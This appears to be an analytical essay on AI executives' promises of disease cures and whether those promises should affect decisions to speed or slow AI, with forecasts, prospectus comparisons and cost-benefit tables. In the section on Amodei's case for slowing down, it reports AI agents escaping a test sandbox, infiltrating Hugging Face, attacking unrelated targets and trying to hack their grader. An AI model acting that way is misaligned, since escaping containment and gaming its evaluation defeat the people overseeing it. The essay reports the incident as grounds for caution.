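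One concrete proxy for progress against pandemics is the time from identifying a pathogen to having a vaccine. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID virus on January 11, 2020, and Britain authorized a fully tested vaccine 326 days later. Researchers had given the first volunteer an experimental vaccine after about 65 days, so most of the wait came after the design was finished. Metaculus' *Drugs approved by FDA in 2035* lists a similar question that counts the days from the first confirmed US case of a new pandemic.

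| By the end of | Proxy | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | In a surprise drill, researchers have doses ready for human testing within 30 days of receiving an unfamiliar genome | About 65 days in 2020 |
| 2031 | Experts' estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic is lower than their estimate for 2028 | The Forecasting Research Institute's survey |
| 2036 | Regulators authorize a tested vaccine within 100 days of a new pandemic pathogen's genome being published | 326 days in 2020 |

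The drill avoids the wait for a pandemic. The second proxy is necessary because AI could also help attackers. If better vaccines halved the deaths in each epidemic but AI tripled the number of epidemics, deaths would rise by half. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 generalist forecasters about epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The experts predicted that the risk of such epidemics would rise substantially if language models passed certain capability tests.

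Speakers could propose similar proxies for nuclear war, such as the number of warheads ready to launch within minutes. Even together, all these proxies would measure only whether particular defenses were improving. Someone who claims that AI will cut extinction risk to nearly zero would also need to explain which proxies cover the unforeseen dangers that make up more than a third of Ord's estimate of non-AI risk.

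### Forecasts that already exist

Several groups have already collected numerical forecasts on parts of these claims. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports an expert panel's summer 2026 forecasts of health under slow and rapid AI progress. An earlier round, the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), covered sales of AI-discovered drugs. Metaculus' *How many drugs will be approved by the FDA in 2035?* (2020) has 19 forecasters. In *Will the FDA accept an Investigational New Drug (IND) application*, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether the agency would let a company start human trials based only on computer simulations.

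| Question | Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 (2.5 million in 2023) | Forecasting Research Institute experts | 1.65 million if AI progress is slow, 500,000 if rapid |
| US life expectancy in 2100 (79 now) | Forecasting Research Institute experts | 85 if slow, 95 if rapid |
| Share of recently approved US drugs' sales that comes from AI-discovered drugs in 2040 | Forecasting Research Institute panel | Experts 25%, superforecasters 45% |
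| Drugs the FDA approves in 2035 | Metaculus | 69 |
| FDA accepts evidence from simulations alone by the end of 2035 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 9% |

The life expectancy forecast shows most clearly that Amodei and the experts disagree about how much advanced AI would do for medicine, as well as about when it will arrive. In the institute's rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, which is close to Amodei's powerful AI. Given such AI, Amodei thinks the human lifespan could double to 150 within a decade, while the median expert expects Americans to live to 95 by the end of the century. In explaining their infectious disease forecasts, many panelists doubted that AI-discovered treatments would matter much soon, because poverty and weak health systems keep death rates high.

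The forecast of 69 approvals is also far below a tenfold acceleration. The FDA approved about 50 new drugs in 2024, so a tenfold increase would mean about 500, and three-quarters of the Metaculus forecasts are below 116. But the question opened in 2020 and very few people have answered it, so it deserves little weight.

Experts disagree with company leaders about timing too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert's midpoint estimate for the date is 2050. The survey defines AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. If Amodei's ten years began in 2050, they would end in 2060.

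But these experts have already underestimated AI once. In 2025, they gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027. AI solved two in 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis. This is a good reason to distrust their dates for mathematics and AGI, but a weaker reason to distrust their health forecasts, because health outcomes depend on hospitals and governments as well as on AI's abilities.

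Anthropic has compared its employees' expectations of AI with the public's. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of responding staff, but only 39% of US adults, expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, and adds that both groups had similar views of what AI can do now. When the researchers put each group's answers into an economic model, the median forecast for US growth in 2030 was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public.

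Anthropic's staff may know about unreleased models, but they work for a company that benefits if people share their optimism. The survey also has no rule for deciding who was right. Nobel committees often wait decades to award a prize, and a discovery that deserves one may not help patients for many years. A panel of past laureates could judge AI's best discovery at the end of 2030 if someone appointed them and wrote the criteria now.

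### Gamed measures and late answers

Once a measure becomes a target, people find ways to improve the number without improving what it stands for, a problem often called Goodhart's law. A company could reach a target for trial entries by testing weak drugs it would otherwise have dropped, so the disease markers also include success in Phase 2. Amodei likewise wants the biological markers for testing drugs against aging to be "non-Goodhart-able", so that a drug cannot improve a patient's test results without slowing aging itself.

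Approvals can rise for a similar reason. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) predicts that drug companies will push for shorter or smaller trials, and sometimes for approval without a traditional trial of whether the drug works. If the FDA agreed, the number of approved AI drugs could double while patients gained nothing. The judge should therefore count only drugs that met a fixed standard of evidence, and should check a few years later whether patients who took them lived longer or spent less time ill.

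Governments may have to act before such evidence is available. The Global Burden of Disease study published its figures for 2023 in 2025, so the results for 2036 might not appear until 2038. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 25% chance that the US, UK or EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. If that is right, the first such restriction is as likely as not to come before anyone knows how many AI-discovered drugs have passed Phase 2 by 2031. Of the disease markers, only the number of drugs entering trials by 2028 would be known in time.

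## What the companies' interests and conduct show

Governments will probably have to act before most of the clinical results are in, so they will rely partly on what AI leaders tell them. Whether those leaders mean what they say, whether they are right, and whether they act as if it were true are separate questions, and good evidence on one can be useless for the others. A man who sells shares in a gold mine, for example, may sincerely believe that the hill is full of gold and be wrong, or he may be right and spend his investors' money on something other than mining.

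### How much a financial interest should count

Anthropic's share price should affect how much weight listeners give Amodei's forecast, but it cannot refute the forecast, because it has no effect on how hard cancer is to cure.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance of a cure for cancer within ten years, and a 90% chance that an AI company's chief executive would predict the cure if it were coming. If a chief executive with nothing to gain would predict a cure only 10% of the time when none was coming, hearing the prediction should raise the listener's estimate to 69%. If a chief executive who is selling shares would do so 60% of the time, the estimate should rise only to 27%.

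This discount applies only to what the listener takes on trust. Amodei's 2024 essay gives reasons that readers can check for themselves, and the quality of those reasons doesn't depend on who wrote them. He gave investors little more than "I think" to support his November 2026 forecast, so the discount applies to it.

The companies' financial interests are large. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (June 2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion. Drug companies are also potential customers. In *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks* (2026), experts told CBS News that Anthropic's drug discovery product, Claude Science, could be lucrative. Google's sister company Isomorphic Labs signed deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis in January 2024 that paid $82.5 million upfront and could pay almost $3 billion more if the work succeeds.

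Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he held no shares in OpenAI. But he had put $180 million of his own money into Retro Biosciences, which is trying to extend healthy life, and $375 million into the fusion company Helion. These investments suggest that he believes longer lives and abundant energy are achievable, but they also give him a financial reason to promote both.

### The video and the prospectus

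Amodei predicted the end of four kinds of disease in a video that Anthropic made for people considering buying its shares. Marcus wrote that the medical promises in it "would have made Elizabeth Holmes blush". Holmes founded Theranos, which claimed to run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood, and a jury convicted her in 2022 of defrauding investors. Marcus had just published an essay on why he would not buy Anthropic's shares, and he called the video a reason for everyone else not to buy them either. Rami Elghandour, a biotechnology executive quoted by TechSpot, said that making such claims in a share pitch reeked "of desperation".

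The comparison between Amodei and Holmes is fair in one respect, since both founders made medical promises to investors who mostly could not judge the biology. But Holmes misled people about what her machines could already do, while Amodei made a forecast. Marcus gives reasons to think the forecast is wrong, such as that cancer is more than one disease. He gives no evidence that Amodei doesn't believe his own forecast.

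Two weeks before the video, Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document in which a company must describe itself and its risks before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes the prospectus on disease.

| | Video, November 2026 | Prospectus, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Diseases "will be relics of the past" | AI "potentially curing" diseases |
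| Date | Less than a decade | None in the passage on disease |
| On both lists | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease |
| On one list only | Mental illness | Rare genetic diseases, major infectious diseases |

The prospectus's list does not include mental illness, the disease Marcus most doubts AI will cure. Anthropic was also careful in describing its own results, saying that the enzyme system Claude found "might have the potential" to become a tool, "perhaps for gene editing". The broadest statement of benefits, which CBS News quotes in *Anthropic files for IPO* (2026), calls the spread of AI "one of the largest opportunities in history to improve how humans live and work". No outcome would prove that statement false, because an opportunity can go unused.

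Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so lawyers have a reason to prefer "potentially". The softer wording therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's founders privately doubt that AI will bring cures. But they were willing to put that wording in a legal document, which makes it the best starting point for finding their considered position.

The two documents differ more on risk. Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, or 28%, compared with about 15% of SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic told investors that its models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place. It also warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that some of its own people share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's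 S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic accident.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the same document and concluded that Anthropic was playing down the danger. He found that the document mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats controlling AI as an ordinary engineering problem. Both readings are possible because much of the 93 pages covers ordinary business troubles, such as losing staff or a big customer.

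Listing risks also requires little sacrifice from a company. It protects the company from later lawsuits, and it may help Anthropic sell shares. Critics quoted by Bloomberg call Anthropic's warnings "doom marketing", because a product dangerous enough to threaten humanity must also be very powerful. In the video, Amodei said the company that "gets the risks right" will be the one society trusts to build the benefits. Anthropic's warnings are therefore weaker evidence of candor than they would be from a company that sold itself on benefits alone.

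### Signs that the leaders mean it

Choices that go against the speaker's own interests are better evidence of sincerity. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute might lead customers to delay purchases or not buy at all. The company's refusal suggests that its leaders mean what they say about misuse, but it isn't evidence for their claims about cures.

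On cures, Amodei's life before Anthropic is more informative. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that his father died in 2006 of an illness that was then fatal about half the time. Within four years, a new treatment was curing 95% of patients. Amodei was studying theoretical physics at Princeton when his father died, and he switched to biology to work on human disease. He did so 15 years before Anthropic existed, so a wish to sell its shares cannot explain the switch. He has also spoken of his own cancer. In August 2026, Constantin reported Amodei's admission that AI companies had not delivered on their big promises. The admission is further evidence of sincerity, because it came three months before the shares began trading.

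Sincere people can still be badly wrong. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that people in Silicon Valley "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity". But she called it an echo chamber and said someone inside it might not ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). If Kreps is right, proof that Amodei is sincere should do little to raise confidence in the dates he predicts.

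### What the companies spend

Someone who thinks AI could soon cure most diseases has a strong reason to fund that work. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on life sciences and curing diseases, jobs and the economy, protection against AI's dangers, and community programs. The medical work was to begin with Alzheimer's, public health data and diseases that cause many deaths or a heavy burden of illness. The foundation did not say in the announcement how much each area would get, and none of the four areas is climate change, which Altman had said AI would fix.

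Anthropic has set up a biology laboratory and wants to find treatments for rare diseases, as Reuters reports in *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026). Ortutay reports that at least 5% of Anthropic's stock will go to a "public benefit" fund and that the founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Isomorphic Labs does most of Google's drug work and raised $5 billion in November 2026.

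The table compares these sums with what the same companies plan to spend on AI. Altman said in late 2025 that OpenAI had committed to about $1.4 trillion of computing over eight years, but the company later gave investors a figure of about $600 billion by 2030. The Anthropic total is Mowshowitz's estimate, and the figure for Alphabet, which owns Google, is the company's own forecast from February 2026.

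| Money for benefits | Amount | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, one year, four areas | At least $1 billion | OpenAI's computing plans, $120–175 billion a year | 0.6–0.8% |
| Anthropic's stock pledge | About $48 billion at its June 2026 value | Computing commitments of about $800 billion | 6% |
| Isomorphic Labs' 2026 funding | $5 billion | Alphabet's capital spending in 2026, $175–185 billion | About 3% |

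These ratios make the companies look better than they should, because only part of OpenAI's billion dollars is for medicine, a "public benefit" fund could as easily pay for retraining workers as for vaccines, and Isomorphic's money has to last more than a year. Still, a billion dollars is a lot for medical research. The US National Cancer Institute's annual budget is only about seven times as large.

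No frontier developer publishes the share of its computing that goes to medicine or climate. The nearest figures come from the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to running models for users. The $5 billion would include both research on a better chatbot and research on cancer.

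Spending is an imperfect measure of effort. DeepMind trained the 2020 version of AlphaFold on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors over a few weeks, a tiny part of Google's computing even then. A company could therefore devote a low share of its spending to medicine because it doesn't care much about it, or because useful medical models are cheap.

### Cancer or tutoring

In a September 2025 blog post, *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing, AI could perhaps work out how to cure cancer, or how to tutor every student on Earth. He wrote that with too little computing, people would have to choose between the two, which nobody wants to do, "so let's go build".

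Computers drawing 10 gigawatts all year would use about 88 terawatt-hours, or 18% of what all the world's data centers used in 2025. If the 200 processors that trained AlphaFold drew a kilowatt each, 10 gigawatts would power 50,000 such projects at once. Altman did not explain why a cure for cancer should take 10 gigawatts rather than one or a hundred. The figure matches the plan OpenAI and Nvidia had announced the day before to build at least 10 gigawatts of data centers with Nvidia's chips.

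The choice he described is also less painful than it sounds, because the same data center can be used for cancer research one year and tutoring the next. A shortage of computing power would force people to decide which comes first, and few would put tutoring ahead of a real chance to cure cancer.

A week after the post, OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos. When a user on X mocked the contrast between the app and curing cancer, Altman replied that OpenAI needed the capital mostly for AI that can do science, and that almost all of its research effort was going into AGI. He added that it was nice to show people new products and make them smile, and hopefully to earn some money, given how much computing the company needed.

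OpenAI's use of its computing since then is only partly public. The company says it had about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so the 10 gigawatts were still a plan. Some of its computing has clearly gone to science, including the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that The New York Times reported in 2026. Some goes to teaching. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic economists, found that about 10% of consumer messages up to the middle of that year asked for tutoring or instruction. But the share of messages doesn't show the share of computing, since one video can use as much energy as hundreds of simple questions. OpenAI has not published how much of its computing is used for work on cancer.

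### Do general products pay for cures?

Altman's reply to the user on X gives the companies' general defense, which is that popular products bring in revenue to pay for the computing needed to build more general models, and these will eventually do medical research. On this view, counting only the money labeled "medicine" is a mistake because the whole budget supports the search for cures.

This defense has some historical support. Google used its income, most of it from advertising, to fund DeepMind through years of losses, during which DeepMind built AlphaFold. The defense also fits what the leaders say they believe. If Amodei is right that powerful AI would bring a century of progress in biology in a decade, the fastest way to a cure may be to build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose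 to its rivals if it fails at this.

But the defense would excuse almost any product, since a video app, a shopping assistant and a casino could all fund research. It also covers only the part of the problem that better models can solve. Amodei accepts that clinical trials, scarce data and slow experiments limit medicine, and these limits won't disappear as soon as powerful AI arrives. Setting up trial networks and collecting good data both take years, so a company that expected many excellent new drugs by 2030 would want to start funding both now. The OpenAI Foundation's work on public health data is an example. One percent of Anthropic's computing commitments would be $8 billion, more than the National Cancer Institute's yearly budget.

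Anthropic's founders would have trouble blaming shareholders if they chose not to spend that money. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders, and the law requires the company to weigh its public purpose against profit. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, which the company could do without curing any disease. Kreps expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes expensive.

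## Whether the claims bear on the choice to build or slow AI

Even a sincere and correct promise of cures matters to a decision only if the best choice would be different if the promise were false. Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a bridge. The number of people who will cross it over the next fifty years matters to that decision. If an engineer later asks for a month to inspect the cables before opening day, the town should compare the crossings lost in that month with the chance that the inspection prevents a collapse, and a forecast of twice as much traffic in year 40 should not change its answer.

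### Building AI and slowing it are different choices

The size of the promised benefit matters to someone choosing between building advanced AI and never building it, because they have to compare everything AI would achieve with all the risk it would bring. Suppose AI would save 10 million lives a year for 40 years, or 400 million in total, but has a 2% chance of killing all eight billion people. That chance amounts to 160 million expected deaths, so by a simple count of deaths, building AI is better. If AI would save only one million lives a year, the total falls to 40 million and never building it is better.

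Much less is at stake in a one-year slowdown, in both benefits and risk. It gives up roughly one year of benefits and removes only the part of the risk that a year of safety work can remove. The table uses the same two levels of benefit and counts only the deaths that the decision affects.

| Lives AI would save each year | Extinction risk removed by a one-year slowdown | Expected deaths if companies keep going | Expected deaths if they slow down | Better option |
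|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 percentage point | 80 million | 10 million | Slow down |
| 10 million | 0.05 points | 4 million | 10 million | Keep going |
| 1 million | 1 percentage point | 80 million | 1 million | Slow down |
| 1 million | 0.05 points | 4 million | 1 million | Slow down |

If a year of safety work lowers the risk by one percentage point, slowing down is better whether AI would save one million lives a year or ten million. A government that was sure of that reduction could decide without knowing whether the medical claims were true. If the year lowers the risk by only 0.05 points, the choice depends on how many lives AI would save.

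A larger benefit from AI also makes a catastrophe worse. If superintelligence would let people live for centuries, everyone would lose those centuries in an extinction, while only those who died waiting would lose them in a delay. In Bostrom's timing model, if AI risk is 10% and superintelligence would give people 1,400 more years, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least 2.2 percentage points or so. If superintelligence would give them only 140 more years, a tenth as many, the required cut falls by less than a third, to about 1.6 points.

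### Amodei's case for slower progress

In September 2026, Amodei opened *We Must Pace the Frontier* by repeating his forecast of cures, then asked the industry to slow down. Neither of his two reasons for slowing down was about the benefits of AI.

One reason was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build the next generation of AI. Amodei wrote that this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. His other reason was an incident at OpenAI in which AI agents broke out of their confined environment during testing and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Amodei wrote that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm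 could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He also explained why he had not wanted to slow down in 2023, when people proposed a pause. He thought the important question was what anyone would do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so studying them to make later systems safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models a "gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. In the table's terms, he now believes a year of safety work would remove more risk than it would have in 2023.

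Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. None of these steps would stop companies from training new models.

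### The replies from rivals and from Trump

The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Musk replied "Dario is right" and that Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development. Altman also promised similar outside oversight at OpenAI. Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026) reports that Hassabis gave more cautious support. Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis had made some of the best-known promises about AI, and all four supported slowing it to some degree without withdrawing those promises.

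President Trump was less receptive, saying the day after the essay appeared that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that "won't happen". He wanted the United States to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins". David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called the reaction a "panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own and argued that product liability, rather than an approval system, should discipline them.

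In these remarks, Trump defended developing AI quickly without mentioning cures. He denied that the risk was real and argued that the country had to keep its lead. If there is no risk, slowing down would not reduce it, and even a small medical benefit would be reason enough to continue. If the risk is real, a government would have to weigh the benefit lost through a slowdown against the risk it would remove, and Trump did not do this.

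At the end of September, Trump met the companies' leaders at the White House. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, a central part of Amodei's third step (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). However, Amodei later praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

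### What the proposed delays would cost

In the second part of his essay, published in November, Amodei objected to the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that careful training, safeguards and regulation can make the risk very small, so people have to decide how to build AI as well as whether to. This matters for the pace of development because, if the chance were fixed, waiting would not reduce it, and the only choice would be whether to build AI at all.

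Amodei proposed a law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace frontier AI development. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve later ones.

Lifland used a forecasting model to estimate how much such measures would delay advanced AI. The table converts those delays into cancer deaths, on the deliberately generous assumption that AI would end all cancer deaths and that any delay to AI would delay the cure by the same amount.

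| Measure | Estimated delay to advanced AI | Extra cancer deaths | Cut in extinction risk that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days | 55,000–82,000 | About one in 100,000 to 150,000 |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | 4 weeks | 770,000 | About one in 10,000 |
| 60–90-day waiting period for every new model | 3.5–5 months | 2.9–4.2 million | About one in 1,900 to 2,700 |

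Anthropic has committed to trying the 14-day period as an experiment. Lifland thinks that the model slightly underestimates the effect of delaying a training run and that all the estimates for waiting periods are very uncertain.

The actual harm to patients would probably be smaller. Amodei's waiting period restricts the use of a new model in AI research, but not in biology. A cancer laboratory with access to the model could use it from the first day, and would only have to wait longer for better models.

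Drug regulation could further reduce the number of lives lost by slowing AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote in June that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through regulation, and that AI will "jam or overload this system" unless governments reform it. While drugs wait in a queue, slowing the supply of new ones causes few deaths. But the reforms he wants, such as accepting computer simulations in place of some experiments, would shorten the queue. Patients would then get new drugs sooner, and slowing AI would do them more harm.

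### Did the benefits ever decide the pace?

One possible explanation for Amodei's position is that his promises of cures were never enough to decide how fast to build AI. Another is that they were once a reason to build it quickly, but his estimate of the risk rose while the benefits stayed the same.

An August 2025 interview supports the view that the promise of cures does not settle whether to build or slow AI. In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, the podcast's host, John Collison, asked whether the biggest danger was too little AI, since slower progress would mean losing so much human welfare. Amodei replied that he understood the stakes because members of his family had died of diseases that became curable a few years later. But he also said he would accept 9% economic growth instead of 10% to "buy insurance against all of these risks".

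This premium amounts to a delay of about a year per decade. An economy growing at 10% a year becomes 2.6 times as large in ten years, while one growing at 9% takes about 11 years to reach the same size. If medical progress slowed in proportion, a cure due in ten years would arrive about a year late. Amodei was therefore already willing to accept a delay similar to the "extra year or two" he asked for in 2026, although he was talking about growth and didn't say how much risk the delay would remove.

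Amodei's view of the risk did change, however. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz read Amodei's January 2026 essay as essentially affirming the race, because Amodei said that others would go ahead regardless. By September, Amodei was calling for slower progress and pointing to two new developments, self-improving AI and the Hugging Face incident. If he thought AI would save 10 million lives a year, he could have moved from "keep going" to "slow down" solely because he now thought extra time would remove more risk.

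Both explanations are partly right, but they leave out whether a slowdown was possible. In the 2025 interview, Amodei said stopping or pausing the technology was impossible because the country's adversaries would continue and "many trillions of dollars of capital" stood against him. He did not argue that patients' deaths would make a pause wrong. A year later, his main rivals publicly agreed with him, which made a coordinated slowdown look less hopeless.

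In November, Amodei included the benefits among his reasons for rejecting "stopping or pausing AI development". The total benefit is a strong reason against stopping forever. A temporary pause is closer to a slowdown, so the harm it does depends on how long it lasts. Amodei treated the two together, and so used an argument against giving up AI to reject a pause that might last only a year.

### Critics who want more, and critics who want none

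Lifland wants such a pause. He would halt AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if those talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and would then go as slowly as possible without falling behind. He does not think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligence safe. If he is right, Amodei's short delays would cause few extra deaths but leave most of the risk in place.

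In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei hopes Anthropic's example will push rivals toward better safety, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

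Other critics doubt that the companies will slow down at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but notes that he was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators inside Anthropic, since badly paid ones would soon apply for jobs there and well-paid ones would depend on the company's funders. Banks accept supervisors in their offices because governments require it. In November, Amodei asked for a similar law, which would give evaluators more authority but would not settle who pays them.

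rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, points out that after agreeing to pace the frontier, the companies released models that seemed to beat their previous best results. This does not prove that they broke their word, because Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast. But he gave no rate of progress that would count as too fast, so outsiders cannot tell a paced frontier from an unpaced one. If the companies have not slowed down, they have neither cost patients any time nor gained any for safety work.

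Accelerationists object to any slowdown. Andreessen's reasoning implies that even a 14-day waiting period would cause deaths, and the table above suggests that it could. wolajacy fears that a pause would drive investors away and argues that AI progress would then depend on computing getting cheaper, which happens slowly, so a short pause could become a very long one.

This argument makes the total benefit relevant again. Suppose a one-year pause has a 5% chance of lasting 40 years, and AI would save 10 million lives a year. The expected loss rises from 10 million lives to about 30 million, and to offset that loss the pause has to cut extinction risk by about one in 270 instead of one in 800. The argument is weaker against pacing, because companies would keep training and selling new models, and investors would still have a reason to fund them.

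Some people who want AI quickly may prefer to pace its development. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Haste could delay AI if it led to an accident that frightened the public. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, Germany decided to close all its own nuclear plants. If a similar reaction to an AI disaster would delay cures by ten years, a few months of caution that prevented the disaster would bring them sooner.

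### Postponed benefits and permanent losses

Most people would still get AI's benefits if it were delayed, but nobody would get them if AI caused extinction. On the generous assumptions used earlier, a one-year slowdown would lead to 45 million extra deaths over ten years, about 0.6% of the people now alive. The other 99.4% would get whatever AI offered them about a year late.

The difference is greater for people who care about the distant future. A commenter on the 2025 interview cites Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked with Amodei at OpenAI. Christiano argues that material progress must reach a limit long before humanity's history ends. At 2% growth a year, for example, the economy would be about 10⁸⁶ times larger after 10,000 years, a number greater than common estimates of the atoms in the observable universe. Growth must stop well before then, and people living after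 it stops will be about equally well off whether AI arrived in 2030 or 2040, whereas extinction would mean that they never lived. The commenter doubts this will persuade many people, because few care about what happens thousands of years from now.

Some harms from AI would be temporary. The internet takeover that Amodei fears within a year would be extremely expensive, but people could rebuild afterwards, and courts could make the company responsible pay some of the cost. Sacks's preference for product liability makes more sense for a disaster like this than for extinction. After an extinction, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit, so regulators would have to act beforehand.

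Delay also causes permanent losses. The new treatment came too late to help Amodei's father, and a patient who dies during a slowdown likewise gets no benefit from a cure that arrives a year late. The longer the delay, the more people die waiting. If a slowdown lasted a century, nearly everyone alive today would die before it ended, and for them it would be the same as never building AI.
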